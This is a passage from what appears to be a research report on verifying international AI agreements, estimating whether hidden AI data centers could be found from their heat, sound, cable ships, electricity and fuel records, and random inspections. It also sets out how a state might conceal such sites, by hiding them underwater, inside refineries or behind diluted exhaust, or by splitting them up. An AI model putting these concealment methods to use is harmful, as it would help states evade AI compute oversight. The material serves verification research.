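Zhang and von Hippel give K, the rate at which water loses heat to the air and sky, as 20 to 40 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. At a K of 30, a 100 MW site would keep 3.3 square kilometres of water, or more than 300 Landsat pixels, 1°C warmer. The heat would have to spread evenly over 11 square kilometres to keep the average rise below 0.3°C, but the water near the outfall would be much warmer than the rest.

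Heat discharged into a lake can show up clearly in satellite images. Landsat 5 images of Lake Kyzyltash, beside the Soviet plutonium complex at Ozersk, show warm water extending along the eastern side, up to 10°C warmer than the rest of the lake in 1987 and up to 15°C warmer in 1993. The complex's reactors were far larger than a 100 MW data center, but a proportionately smaller warm area would still cover many pixels.

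### The temperature rise above an underwater cluster

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 150 to 200 MW, in the open sea. They assume 75 to 100 sealed 2 MW pods, covering 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed at a depth of about 35 metres. Seawater would cool the pods, and a cable would bring power and data from the shore.

No existing underwater data center is close to that size. Microsoft ran one 240 kW capsule with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020 as part of Project Natick, and ended the project in 2024. A Chinese facility off Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026, but part of it stands above the water. Even a single pod, at the assumed 2 MW, would use more power than any independently verified underwater deployment.

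To estimate the signal at the surface, Teague and colleagues treat the sea as a channel that carries the heat away:

temperature rise = heat / (c × current speed × width × depth of the warmed layer)

Here c is the heat capacity of seawater, about 4.0 million joules per cubic metre per degree. They take 0.3°C as the largest rise that natural variation would hide, because sea-surface temperatures in the steadier ocean basins vary by about 0.3 to 0.5°C. For 200 MW, a cluster 100 metres wide and a warmed layer 10 metres deep, the current must then be at least

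200,000,000 / (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres a second

This is about a fifth or a sixth of a slow walking pace. Teague and colleagues state that coastal currents are usually much faster, though they cite no measurements, and conclude that thermal detection is unlikely on most open coasts. For calm water, they assume that wind moves the water at only 0.005 metres a second and calculate a temperature rise of about 0.7 to 2.4°C. The first, fifth and sixth rows below are their cases, and the others each change one assumption in the first.

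| Case | Heat (MW) | Current (m/s) | Width (m) | Warmed layer (m) | Rise (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open coast, densest cluster | 200 | 0.17 | 100 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Slower current | 200 | 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Wider cluster | 200 | 0.17 | 300 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Heat mixed down to the seabed | 200 | 0.17 | 100 | 35 | 0.08 |
| Calm water, mixed down to the seabed | 150 | 0.005 | 300 | 35 | 0.7 |
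| Calm water in summer | 150 | 0.005 | 300 | 10 | 2.4 |

The result therefore depends heavily on conditions at the particular site, and several of the assumptions are open to question.

The most doubtful assumption is the depth of the warmed layer. Teague and colleagues use 10 metres because in summer a warm layer floats on colder water and the two mix little. But pods at 35 metres would sit in the cold water. If the surface is 5°C warmer than the bottom, bottom water that the pods warm by 1°C is still too dense to rise into the warm layer, so most of the heat stays below. The summer figures may therefore greatly overstate what a satellite could detect.

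In winter the water is often nearly the same temperature from top to bottom, so warm water can rise, mixing with its surroundings on the way. A standard formula for rising plumes suggests that the water above a single 2 MW pod would be only about 0.1 to 0.2°C warmer than its surroundings after rising 30 metres. The water would warm more only if it passed over the pods repeatedly or lingered there.

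Tides can make that happen. The formula assumes a steady current, but on most coasts the tidal current slows almost to nothing and reverses about four times a day. In one hour, 200 MW would warm the top 10 metres of water above the densest cluster by about 1°C, if all the heat reached that layer and stayed there. The real rise would be smaller, but an inspector should still give priority to images taken near slack water. High and low tide come about 50 minutes later each day, so a satellite that always passes at the same hour will pass over at slack water on some days.

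The 0.3°C threshold is also only approximate, because it describes how much the temperature of large ocean regions varies over time, whereas an inspector would compare one patch of sea with the water next to it in the same image. Temperatures usually vary less between neighboring patches, which makes detection easier. An inspector could also average many images, because a data center stays in one place while most natural patches drift. If the variations were independent from image to image, averaging 25 images would reduce a scatter of 0.3°C to 0.06°C. Averaging would not remove permanent coastal patterns, such as those caused by river mouths and shallows that warm quickly.

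The estimate for calm water is more reliable. It ignores heat lost to the air, but at a rise of 2.4°C the 9 hectares above the cluster would lose only about 6 MW of the 150 MW this way. The water would carry the rest away, warming several square kilometres slightly before the heat escaped. A thermal satellite has the best chance of finding pods in a sheltered bay or a lake, even though such places might seem convenient for hiding them.

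### Why a sharper thermal image helps little at sea

Teague and colleagues argue that HotSat-2's sharper images don't solve the problem, because the satellite records only mid-wave infrared. To measure absolute sea temperature, scientists normally compare two bands near 11 and 12 micrometres. Water vapour in the air absorbs these bands differently, so scientists can use the difference to correct for it. Sensors with both bands, such as VIIRS, produce much coarser images.

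This objection is somewhat too strong, because an inspector needs only the temperature difference between neighbouring patches of water, and the air above them is nearly the same. At night, when sunlight does not glint off the waves, a mid-wave sensor could in principle measure that difference. Sharper images would not help, however. The warm patch would be a hundred metres wide or more but only a few tenths of a degree warmer than the water around it, so dividing it into thousands of small pixels does not make it stand out from natural variation.

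A discharge has to be very large, like a power station's, before it is easy to see. Teague and colleagues cite satellite images that tracked warm water from the Younggwang nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 kilometres. The plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW. If that is its electrical output, it releases roughly twice that much heat into the sea, or about 60 times as much as the underwater cluster. It also releases the heat at the surface, from one point.

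### Listening for the transformers

An underwater cluster would also make a steady hum. Transformers on alternating current vibrate at twice the supply frequency, which produces a tone at 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate that 75 to 100 pods together would produce 127 to 147 decibels at 1 metre. A single offshore wind turbine produces about 156. These figures use the underwater decibel scale, on which the same sound intensity is about 62 decibels higher than on the scale used in air.

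They assume that the sound level falls by 15 × log₁₀(distance in metres) and that a listener can pick out the tone down to about 75 decibels. The quieter source would then be audible at about 3 kilometres and the louder one at about 60. Shallow water absorbs more sound over long distances than this formula allows, so they estimate roughly 5 to 20 kilometres. That estimate is uncertain because they put the error in the source level at 15 decibels either way, which changes the distance tenfold in their formula.

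The American navy's fixed listening network can detect very faint sounds hundreds of kilometres away, but it depends on a layer of deep ocean, roughly 600 to 1,200 metres down, that carries sound efficiently. It could not detect a cluster on a shallow coast. An inspector would need sensors nearby, and at a range of 5 to 20 kilometres they would be inside the 22 kilometres of territorial sea that a coastal state controls. A sonobuoy, a floating microphone that sends its data by radio, lasts up to eight hours. Two of them are enough to locate a source by comparing the direction of the sound at each.

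The hum alone would not identify an underwater data center, because ships' generators, wind farms, offshore platforms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. The inspector would look for a source that never moves and does not match any declared installation, then send an underwater vehicle with sonar to image the seabed. A few passes could cover 9 hectares. An alert host would notice the vehicle, so Teague and colleagues recommend that an agreement explicitly allow such surveys. A state's refusal to allow seabed sensors and surveys would itself be a reason for suspicion.

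### Repair visits and cable ships

Large training runs break down often. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians on land can reconnect a loose cable or clean an optical connector in minutes. In today's underwater designs, nobody can reach the hardware until a ship lifts the whole pod.

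Many interruptions do not need a repair visit, because software can restart the work on spare machines. Natick's servers also failed at about an eighth the rate of comparable servers on land, perhaps because the capsule held dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to bump into anything. But Natick had no AI chips, and nitrogen does not prevent faults in optical connections. Teague and colleagues expect that a state would have to accept long delays and a lot of spare equipment, or send ships often enough for satellites to detect them. Nobody knows how often ships would need to visit, because no one has trained a large model underwater.

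Construction is the best time to detect such a site. Satellite photos and radar images can't show pods 35 metres underwater, but both can show the ships that install them. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the heavy power cables that a cluster would need. Commercial ships broadcast their identity and position, so analysts can flag a ship that appears in a radar image but isn't broadcasting, as they already do to enforce sanctions and fishing rules.

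Teague and colleagues also propose monitoring the shipyards that could make the pods, since only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. This probably overstates how hard the pods are to build. At a depth of 35 metres, the outside pressure is only about 3.5 atmospheres higher than at the surface, far less than a submarine has to withstand, and some designs fill the pod with liquid so that its walls carry almost no load. The cable ships are better to monitor, as is the point on the coast where a cable for 150 to 200 MW joins the grid.

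A cable for an offshore wind farm needs the same kind of ship, so an inspector would have to check that the declared wind farm exists and that the cable leads to it. A state could also lay its cable before an agreement took effect. The inspector would then need archived satellite images and ship-tracking records from those years.

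## Looking for heat mixed with another plant's or covered from view

Teague and colleagues think an undeclared data center is less likely to be on the seabed than underground or disguised as industry on land. To disguise one as industry, an operator could put the computers inside a larger facility, the host plant, and leave their coolers in plain view among the plant's own. An inspector would see real cooling equipment with an obvious purpose. How well this works depends on how much heat the host plant already sheds through similar equipment and whether anyone independent measures the plant's fuel and electricity use.

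### A nuclear plant with 5% more heat

A nuclear plant turns about a third of its reactor's heat into electricity. A plant producing 1,000 MW of electricity sheds about 2,000 MW of heat through cooling towers or into a lake, a river or the sea. A hidden 100 MW data center that shared the plant's cooling would add 5% to that heat.

Thermal images are too imprecise to show such a small addition. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes a program that uses a thermal image to estimate how much heat a cooling tower sheds. An American intelligence agency paid for the work because suspected weapons sites use such towers. The program starts from the temperature of the exhaust air, but the user must also know or estimate the weather and the flow of cooling water. Even the exhaust temperature is hard to read from the image, which mostly shows surfaces, not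 air. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2009) gives calculated corrections of about 1 to 9 K for such readings.

Suppose a tower releases saturated air at 30°C on a day when the outside air is at 20°C and 60% humidity. With the same airflow, 5% more heat would warm the exhaust by only about half a degree. An error of 1°C in the exhaust temperature would change the heat estimate by about 9%, which at this nuclear plant is nearly twice the heat of the hidden data center.

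Currents cause a similar problem where a plant warms a body of water. In *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing*, Garrett describes thermal images of five nuclear plants' cooling systems, taken by an experimental American satellite with pixels 20 metres wide. At the Pilgrim plant on the Massachusetts coast, one image shows the warm water moving straight out to sea and another shows it drifting along the shore past the plant's own intake. Such shifts can change the shape of the warm area far more than a 5% increase in heat would. About two years of imaging yielded only 10 to 33 good images under clear skies, and Garrett considers continuous monitoring from satellites or aircraft unfeasible.

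Estimating heat from the visible vapour plume instead of the temperature also leaves large errors. In *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images*, Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues (2023) surrounded a 12-fan tower at a gas power plant with eight cameras and calculated how much heat would produce plumes of the observed size. The tower shed an average of 378 MW, and single estimates were off by an average of 103 MW. The average of all 289 estimates was much closer, at 343 MW.

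Averaging reduces random errors but not the effect of unsuitable weather data. Sobecki and colleagues' average estimate was 98% of the true value when they used data from six airports in cities or on military bases, but 79% when they used data from five rural airports. An inspector who used the same weather stations every time could still look for a lasting increase in heat. An extra 100 MW would have raised the gas plant's average heat by about a quarter, which might stand out after many measurements, but a 5% increase at a nuclear plant probably would not.

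### Comparing fuel, electricity and heat

An energy balance compares the energy that enters a plant with the energy that leaves it. For a power station,

fuel energy = electricity exported + heat shed

A factory's energy balance also includes the energy stored in its products. A hidden data center does not change the total energy leaving the site, because it only turns some of the electricity into heat. At the nuclear plant, a 100 MW data center would reduce electricity exports from 1,000 to 900 MW and raise the heat released from 2,000 to 2,100 MW.

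The operator then has to explain the missing exports. If the explanation is that the reactor ran at 90% power, the plant should have used less fuel and shed less heat. The table leaves out the power that the plant's own pumps and other equipment use.

| Situation | Heat from the reactor (MW) | Electricity exported (MW) | Heat shed (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power, no data center | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
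| Full power, hidden 100 MW data center | 3,000 | 900 | 2,100 |
| Operator's claim of 90% power | 2,700 | 900 | 1,800 |

The false explanation triples the heat discrepancy, from 100 to 300 MW. The plant would be shedding 17% more heat than a reactor at 90% power should, and repeated measurements might show this. It would also use 11% more fuel than the operator claims. The IAEA already tracks the fuel at civilian reactors in most countries. At a gas-fired plant, the inspector could ask for the pipeline company's meter readings.

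Electricity meters would be more precise. According to Parshall, common accuracy classes for billing meters are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5%, or 1 to 5 MW on 1,000 MW. An inspector with one trusted meter on the generator and another on the export line could find the missing 100 MW after subtracting what the plant's own equipment uses, typically about 5% of its output.

These checks depend on data that the operator cannot falsify. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, which a hostile state may refuse. They see power monitoring mainly as a complement to images, since a building that looks ordinary may still use far too much electricity. They also warn that an operator can avoid the grid, and that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generators may make this look normal.

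A military site would be harder to check. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state might generate substantial power in secret. Outsiders probably wouldn't know the reactor's fuel use or electrical output. They might still notice the heat, because a reactor that supplied a 100 MW data center at the efficiency of a civilian plant would bring the site's total heat output to 300 MW.

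### Parshall's count of possible industrial hosts

Most factories use much less power than a nuclear plant produces, so a hidden data center would be a proportionally larger addition to a factory. Parshall estimates how many American sites could mask one, assuming that a host's average electrical load must be at least five times the hidden load because an increase of more than a fifth would be noticeable.

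For 20,000 H100 chips, which draw about 32 MW with their cooling, the host must therefore use about 160 MW. Parshall finds around fifty industrial sites of roughly that size or larger in the United States. They are refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, metal smelters, chlorine plants and chip factories. Parshall leaves out data centers and bitcoin mines, assuming that an agreement would require their owners to declare them. Smaller loads have many more possible hosts. Parshall estimates fewer than a thousand for 2,048 chips, which draw 3.3 MW, and about 235,000 for 16 chips.

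The five-times rule is an assumption about what people would notice, and Parshall's own test shows that it is not a sharp limit. Parshall added a simulated 16-chip load to the records of 804 electricity meters, mostly on campuses, and used a simple alarm that goes off when a meter's monthly use rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. The alarm missed 17 to 26% of the hidden loads at hosts using one to five times as much power as the load, though under the five-times rule an inspector would notice all of them.

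Better methods might also catch loads below a fifth. But the data included almost no industrial meters, so the result may not apply to refineries or steelworks. The alarm also needs an earlier period for comparison, so if a factory and its hidden data center opened together, there would be no sudden rise to detect.

About half of the fifty sites generate their own power, so the utility's meter may not record the full load. As Parshall argues, the evidence would then be in other records. Such a site could free 32 MW by exporting less electricity or cutting production by a fifth. The grid operator meters exports, American plants report their generation every month, and lower production would appear in industry statistics and emissions reports. The site could instead burn more fuel, but that would raise its fuel purchases and emissions.

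Hosts that can mask the same electrical load can differ greatly in how well they mask the heat. The table gives rough estimates for hosts that each use 160 MW of electricity. The estimates for the smelter and the chlorine plant use the cooling needs from the section on cover stories.

| Host plant | Heat it normally sheds through coolers and towers | Increase from a hidden 32 MW load |
|---|---|---|
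| Aluminium smelter | About 8 MW | About 400% |
| Chlorine plant | About 40 to 53 MW | 60 to 80% |
| Chip factory | Up to about 160 MW | 20% or more |
| Large refinery | Several hundred MW, mostly from burning fuel | Less than 10% |

So many extra coolers would stand out at a smelter in an ordinary image. A refinery would hide them much better because it already has many cooling towers and air coolers. A chip factory also runs chillers day and night, so extra ones would look natural there.

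A host might not need new cooling equipment. Aleman and Garrett report that cooling towers at suspected weapons sites often seem to shed little heat for their size, and often run for long periods with their fans off. A host with that much spare capacity could take on a data center's heat without visible construction outdoors. The inspector would have to look for fans that now run more often, or for new pipes between the towers and a building that should not need them.

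Parshall's count covers only the United States, and other countries have a different mix of industries. China's smelters, for example, made about 44 million tonnes of aluminium in 2024. At 14 megawatt-hours a tonne, they drew an average of about 70,000 MW. If the average smelter used 700 MW, China would have 100 of them, twice Parshall's count for all American industries.

Parshall limits the conclusions to countries where the inspector can trust the meters. A state that owned both the factory and the utility could alter the production figures and the electricity bills together.

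### Heating homes with a data center

A data center could disguise its heat by sending it to a district heating network, which pipes hot water to homes. Meta's data center in Odense, Denmark, openly supplies such a network. Warm air from the servers heats water, and heat pumps then raise the water's temperature to suit the city's network. The original system could supply up to 100,000 megawatt-hours of heat a year, enough for about 6,900 homes. That is an average of 11.4 MW, or about 1.65 kW per home.

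Homes need much less heat in summer, when they use it mainly for hot water. If summer demand is 30% of the annual average, 6,900 homes use only 3.4 MW. A 100 MW data center would produce enough heat over a year for about 60,000 homes, but using all of its heat in July would take about 200,000 homes. A data center that serves a smaller town therefore needs dry coolers, cooling towers or another way to shed heat in summer and whenever the network is closed for repairs.

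Over four months of summer, 100 MW of heat adds up to about a million billion joules. Storing it would mean heating 6.2 million cubic metres of water by 40°C. That is about 30 times the volume of the heat store at Vojens in Denmark, which is one of the largest in the world and easily visible from above.

An operator might instead claim that the heat comes from something other than computers. If the operator says it comes from a gas boiler, the inspector can compare the heat sold with the gas bought. A 90% efficient boiler needs 111 MW of fuel to supply 100 MW of heat. If the operator says it comes from a large heat pump that draws heat from a river, the site should typically use a quarter to a third as much electricity as the heat it delivers, whereas a data center uses about as much electricity as the heat it gives off.

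An electric boiler is a better cover because, like a data center, it turns nearly all its electricity into heat. But a heating company normally runs one when people need heat or when electricity is cheap. A boiler that drew a steady 100 MW through July would need an explanation, especially if coolers beside it were throwing the heat away.

### Screens and diluted exhaust

An operator could try to hide the coolers under a roof or behind a screen. A 100 MW site whose exhaust air is 10 K warmer than the intake air still has to move about 8,300 cubic metres of air a second. If a screen is no larger than the coolers' own openings and blocks half the area, the air has to pass through the gaps twice as fast. This roughly quadruples the resistance, so the fans need more power.

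Warm air may also collect under the cover and flow back into the intakes. If a fifth of the intake air is exhaust, the coolers take in air 2.5 K warmer than the air outside. The site then needs larger coolers or chillers, or its computers have to slow down on hot days.

A cover over the coolers can hide the number and type of fans, which keeps an inspector from using overhead images to estimate the site's computing power. But the exhaust warms a thin screen, which may appear in a thermal image as a warm patch larger than the fans. A solid roof forces the air out at the sides, where an oblique photograph may show the openings. Older images may also show the coolers uncovered.

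An operator can cool the exhaust by diluting it with outside air. Reducing the temperature rise from 10 K to 1 K while carrying the same heat takes ten times the airflow, or 83,000 cubic metres a second. For air moving at 3 metres a second, the openings would total nearly 28,000 square metres, the area of about four football pitches.

Fans working against a modest resistance of 100 pascals, at 60% efficiency, would use about 1.4 MW to move the original airflow. Ten times as many fans, with ten times the openings, would use 14 MW and be 10 decibels louder. Forcing ten times the air through the original openings would take about a thousand times the original fan power, or 1,400 MW, which is impossible for a 100 MW site.

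Dilution could still help hide the heat from a thermal satellite. If the visible surfaces were as cool as the diluted air, they would stand out by only 1 K in a sharp image, which an analyst could easily mistake for an ordinary difference between roofs. A coarser sensor would lose less of the signal because the warm area would be ten times as large. With dilution, coolers that would have raised one Landsat pixel by 2.8 K would raise nearly three pixels by 1 K each. An ordinary image would be more useful here because it would show the huge area of fans or vents.

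### Thermal searches for bitcoin mines in Malaysia

Police in Malaysia have used thermal drones to search, on a much smaller scale, for hidden computers that mine bitcoin with stolen electricity. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes drones flying over rows of shops and abandoned houses to find unexpected heat, while officers on the ground use handheld sensors to detect irregular power use. The authorities recorded about 14,000 illegal mining sites in five years, and the energy ministry put the national utility's losses at about $1.1 billion.

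Malaysian authorities have seized more than 75,000 mining machines and arrested 629 people since 2022, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026). *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) puts the number of raids at 3,049, or about 25 machines per raid. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) reports a recent case in which police seized 71 machines after finding a suspected mining operation at four premises, an average of about 18 per site.

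Twenty-five machines at about 3.5 kW each draw nearly 90 kW, which by Parshall's figures would run about 55 H100 chips with their cooling. Researchers expect satellites to find data centers reliably at 10 MW, more than a hundred times as much, but 90 kW is still a lot of heat for an empty shop. If the shop held 500 cubic metres of air and no heat escaped into the walls or outdoors, the air would warm by 1°C about every seven seconds. So the miners have to let the heat out, and a drone can compare the building with similar ones next door.

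The miners have responded by installing heat shields and moving between empty shops and deserted houses. Some play recordings of nature sounds to mask the machines' noise, but residents have complained to the police about strange bird noises. A heat shield can keep the surface facing a drone cool, but the heat still has to escape elsewhere.

These reports do not give the number of mines that drones found before anyone suspected them, so they provide no detection rate. The police also have other leads. According to Parshall, the utility used smart meters to detect 5,133 cases of electricity theft of all kinds from 2021 to 2025. One large mine, in a half-empty shopping mall by the Strait of Malacca, closed after a TikTok video of it went viral.

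Electricity theft also leaves evidence that a state's secret data center need not leave. When miners bypass their meter, the utility supplies more electricity than its customers' meters record. The British Columbia utility BC Hydro used more than 9,000 measuring points on its grid to look for such gaps, mainly to find cannabis growers who stole power. Parshall points out that this method cannot find a data center that pays for its electricity through a host's meter, because the meter records all the electricity supplied.

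The utility in Malaysia loses money to electricity theft, so it has a reason to search, and the police can fly drones wherever they suspect a mine. A state that hides a data center can pay for its electricity, restrict access to the records and close the airspace. But it could not move a site of tens of megawatts from shop to shop, and inspectors who suspected a site could keep returning to it.

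## Deciding what a cooling finding proves and when to inspect

These checks may leave an inspector with a list of buildings that have more cooling than their stated use seems to need. Most of them will not contain a hidden AI data center, even if the checks are good, because such data centers are rare and many other buildings have large coolers.

### Why most flags are false

Consider a hypothetical country with 5,000 candidate buildings, of which 3 hide AI data centers. An analyst checks every building for suspicious cooling equipment. The check flags 95% of the hidden sites (the hit rate) and 2% of the innocent buildings (the false-alarm rate), so

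true flags = 3 × 0.95 ≈ 3

false flags = 4,997 × 0.02 ≈ 100

Only about one flag in 36 is correct. Raising the hit rate to 100% would barely change this, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would make more than one flag in five correct.

The analyst's prior knowledge matters just as much. If a tip narrows the search to 20 buildings, one of which is a hidden site, a building that the same check flags has a 71% chance of being that site. This is why analysts who already suspected the building at Al Kibar gave so much weight to the water pipes there.

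The false-alarm rate is also hard to know in advance. Parshall tested a detector that looks for the pulsing electrical load of AI training, with its threshold set to allow about one false alarm a day. Most tests came close to that target, but in 3 of the 18 tests that compared the grid's three phases, the detector raised 7 to 13 times as many. The ordinary load had changed since the week used to set the threshold. A false-alarm rate that an analyst measures for cooling equipment in one region or season could be just as wrong in another.

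### When a second sign adds information

Suppose the analyst adds a second check that flags 90% of hidden sites and 5% of innocent buildings. Suppose also that the two checks are independent, so an innocent building flagged by the first is no more likely than any other innocent building to be flagged by the second. The 100 false flags then shrink to 5, and about one remaining flag in three is real. But either check can now miss a hidden site, so the probability that all three hidden sites stay on the list falls from 86% to 63%.

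Large fans and warm coolers are not independent signs, because both result from a large cooling plant. Suppose 2% of all innocent buildings have warm coolers, but 80% of innocent buildings with large fans do, since most owners run the cooling equipment they bought. If 95% of the hidden sites also have warm coolers, thermal imaging leaves 80 false flags, and about one flag in 30 is real. An analyst who wrongly treated the signs as independent would expect only 2 false flags and would think that more than half of the flagged buildings were hidden data centers.

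The thermal image is still useful for ruling out idle and unfinished sites. Scher and Thiergart point out that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. Taking images at different hours could therefore also rule out offices that switch off their cooling at night, but not cold stores.

Electricity records are a better second sign, though weaker than they may seem. Koopmanschap and Barten call images and power data independent. This is true of errors such as cloud cover or a misidentified fan, which don't affect a meter. But nearly all the electricity used in most buildings becomes heat, so an innocent building that needs large coolers usually uses a lot of electricity too. Power data can therefore expose a misread image, but it can't distinguish an AI data center from a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten count 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined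 capacity of 10,275 MW.

The most valuable second sign is one that helps show what activity produces the heat, such as a shipment of AI chips, a former employee's account, or a supposed smelter that receives no alumina.

### How detection weakens with size

Koopmanschap and Barten rate each search method for sites of four sizes, with and without deliberate concealment. The sizes correspond to 100 MW, 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW, at about 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

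| Method | Concealment | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellites | Active | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | None | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Active | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Power monitoring | None | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
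| Power monitoring | Active | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The smaller the site, the more similar buildings there are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

The 10,000 figure rests on the single test of Clymer's classifier, and that test does not show the smallest size that satellites can detect. The ratings for active concealment are more speculative, and Koopmanschap and Barten say these ratings are very uncertain. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be hard to hide.

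An operator who evades one detection method may become more exposed to another. For example, generating electricity on site avoids the grid's meters but adds the generators' heat.

Chip records put a rough upper limit on how many AI chips could be hidden. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

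### What splitting a site does to its cooling

An operator could divide the chips among several smaller sites. The total heat would stay about the same, but each site would release less. If a 100 MW site were split into a hundred 1 MW sites, each would need about 28 square metres of dry-cooler openings instead of 2,800. With cooling towers, each would evaporate up to 36,000 litres of water a day instead of 3.6 million. Each would also be about 20 decibels quieter at a given distance. One large air-cooled chiller would be enough to cool each site.

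Splitting also gives the inspector more chances. If each of n sites has an independent probability p of being found, then

probability of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten sites, a 26% chance of detecting each one is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one. With a hundred sites, 3% is enough. Splitting therefore helps the operator only if the chance of detection per site falls faster than the number of sites rises. Cooling signs probably do weaken that fast somewhere below 10 MW, where the equipment starts to look ordinary. These percentages assume that the sites are independent, which they may not be, because a disguise that works at one may work at all of them.

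The sites also have to train one model together. In the method Parshall considers, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites exchange updates from time to time. Training this way adds little to the total computing needed unless there are many sites with limited memory and slow connections. A training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would take 131 sites with 16 H100 chips each if memory were unlimited, but 298 if each site stayed within the draft treaty's memory limit for unregistered hardware. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take 1,313 sites with unlimited memory and 33,838 within the limit.

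A 16-chip site draws about 26 kW including cooling, as much as 20 American homes. Parshall expects a house with that load would probably need a second air-conditioning unit running all year. A neighbour might notice the unit running in winter, but a satellite search for large coolers would not find it.

### How many random visits it would take

If the signs are too weak to pick out individual buildings, inspectors can visit possible hosts at random. Parshall calculates how many visits this would take in the United States to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site of a hidden network within two years:

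visits per year = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / (2 × d)

N is the number of possible hosts, S the number of hidden sites, g the desired chance of success (0.95) and d the chance that a visit to the right host finds the chips. Parshall's main results use d = 1, meaning that every visit to the right host finds them. The last column of the table assumes that only half of such visits do.

| Training run (operations) | Chips per site | Hidden sites | Visits a year if every visit succeeds | Visits a year if half succeed |
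|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 16 | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10²⁶ | 16 | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10²⁶ | 2,048 | 1 | 329 | 1,525 |
| 10²⁷ | 16 | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |
| 10²⁷ | 2,048 | 12 | 77 | 153 |

For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency OSHA makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Detecting a larger training run takes fewer inspections because the run needs more sites, and inspectors have to find only one of them.

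A visit could fail because the operator switched the chips off, moved them, disguised them as ordinary servers, or hid them well. Halving the success rate usually doubles the number of visits. For a single site, it multiplies the number by 4.6 because inspectors have to return to hosts they have already checked. Parshall notes that even this figure is optimistic, because inspectors who miss the chips at a site once will probably miss them again.

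The table's figures also apply only if inspectors know the size of the hidden sites. If they don't, a run of 10²⁶ operations requires about 6,700 visits a year, even if every visit succeeds. The counts depend on Parshall's five-times rule as well. Allowing for the hidden loads that Parshall's simple alarm missed would roughly double the number of random visits.

Cooling evidence could reduce the number of hosts inspectors need to visit. Parshall's figures for a single 2,048-chip site imply about 690 possible hosts. If images showed that half of them lacked the cooling for another 3.3 MW, inspectors could visit the other half in two years at about 170 visits a year instead of 329. But if there were a 5% chance that the images had wrongly excluded the host with the chips, inspectors would have to visit every remaining host, and never miss the chips when they were there, to have a 95% chance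 of finding them.

### How far size explains the disagreement about secrecy

Epoch AI wrote when announcing its database that it is "hard to hide the massive chillers" that large data centers need. In its explainer on AI data centers, Epoch AI adds that building a gigawatt-scale site takes thousands of people from many organisations, so such a project would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project. About 3,000 people were working at Stargate Abilene in July 2025.

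Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They write that a data center would be hard to find with satellite images and inspections if it were underwater or otherwise hidden and its operator guarded its secrets well. They therefore treat images as a supplement to other methods, such as whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

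Teague and colleagues think disguising a data center as an industrial site would be easier than hiding one underwater, because the equipment could arrive in ordinary shipments and nobody would wonder why people were coming and going. They accept that the industrial site might be easier to detect once built.

Much of the disagreement between Epoch AI and Baker and colleagues comes from the sizes they have in mind. Epoch AI's statements concern sites of around 1,000 MW. Baker and colleagues consider any use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and 5,000 H100s would need only about 10 MW. These views are compatible. Epoch AI told 404 Media that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power, while larger ones are more likely to be reported (404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

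Teague and colleagues' cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents falls in between, at 150 to 200 MW. Under Parshall's five-times rule, a factory hiding it would have to draw 750 to 1,000 MW, which few do. With Vera Rubin chips, the same computing power might take only 28 to 62 MW, so a factory drawing 140 to 310 MW would be enough. Hiding a data center at an industrial site therefore becomes more plausible as chips improve.

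Size explains only part of the disagreement. Epoch AI's evidence comes mostly from companies that announced their projects, while Baker and colleagues assume a state determined to hide one. Nobody has published a test with a deliberately hidden site of 50 or 100 MW, so the disagreement about sites of that size remains unresolved. Both sides see people as a weak point in keeping a site secret. Baker and colleagues expect that building underground or in disguise would require more accomplices, any of whom might talk.

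### When a suspicion justifies a visit

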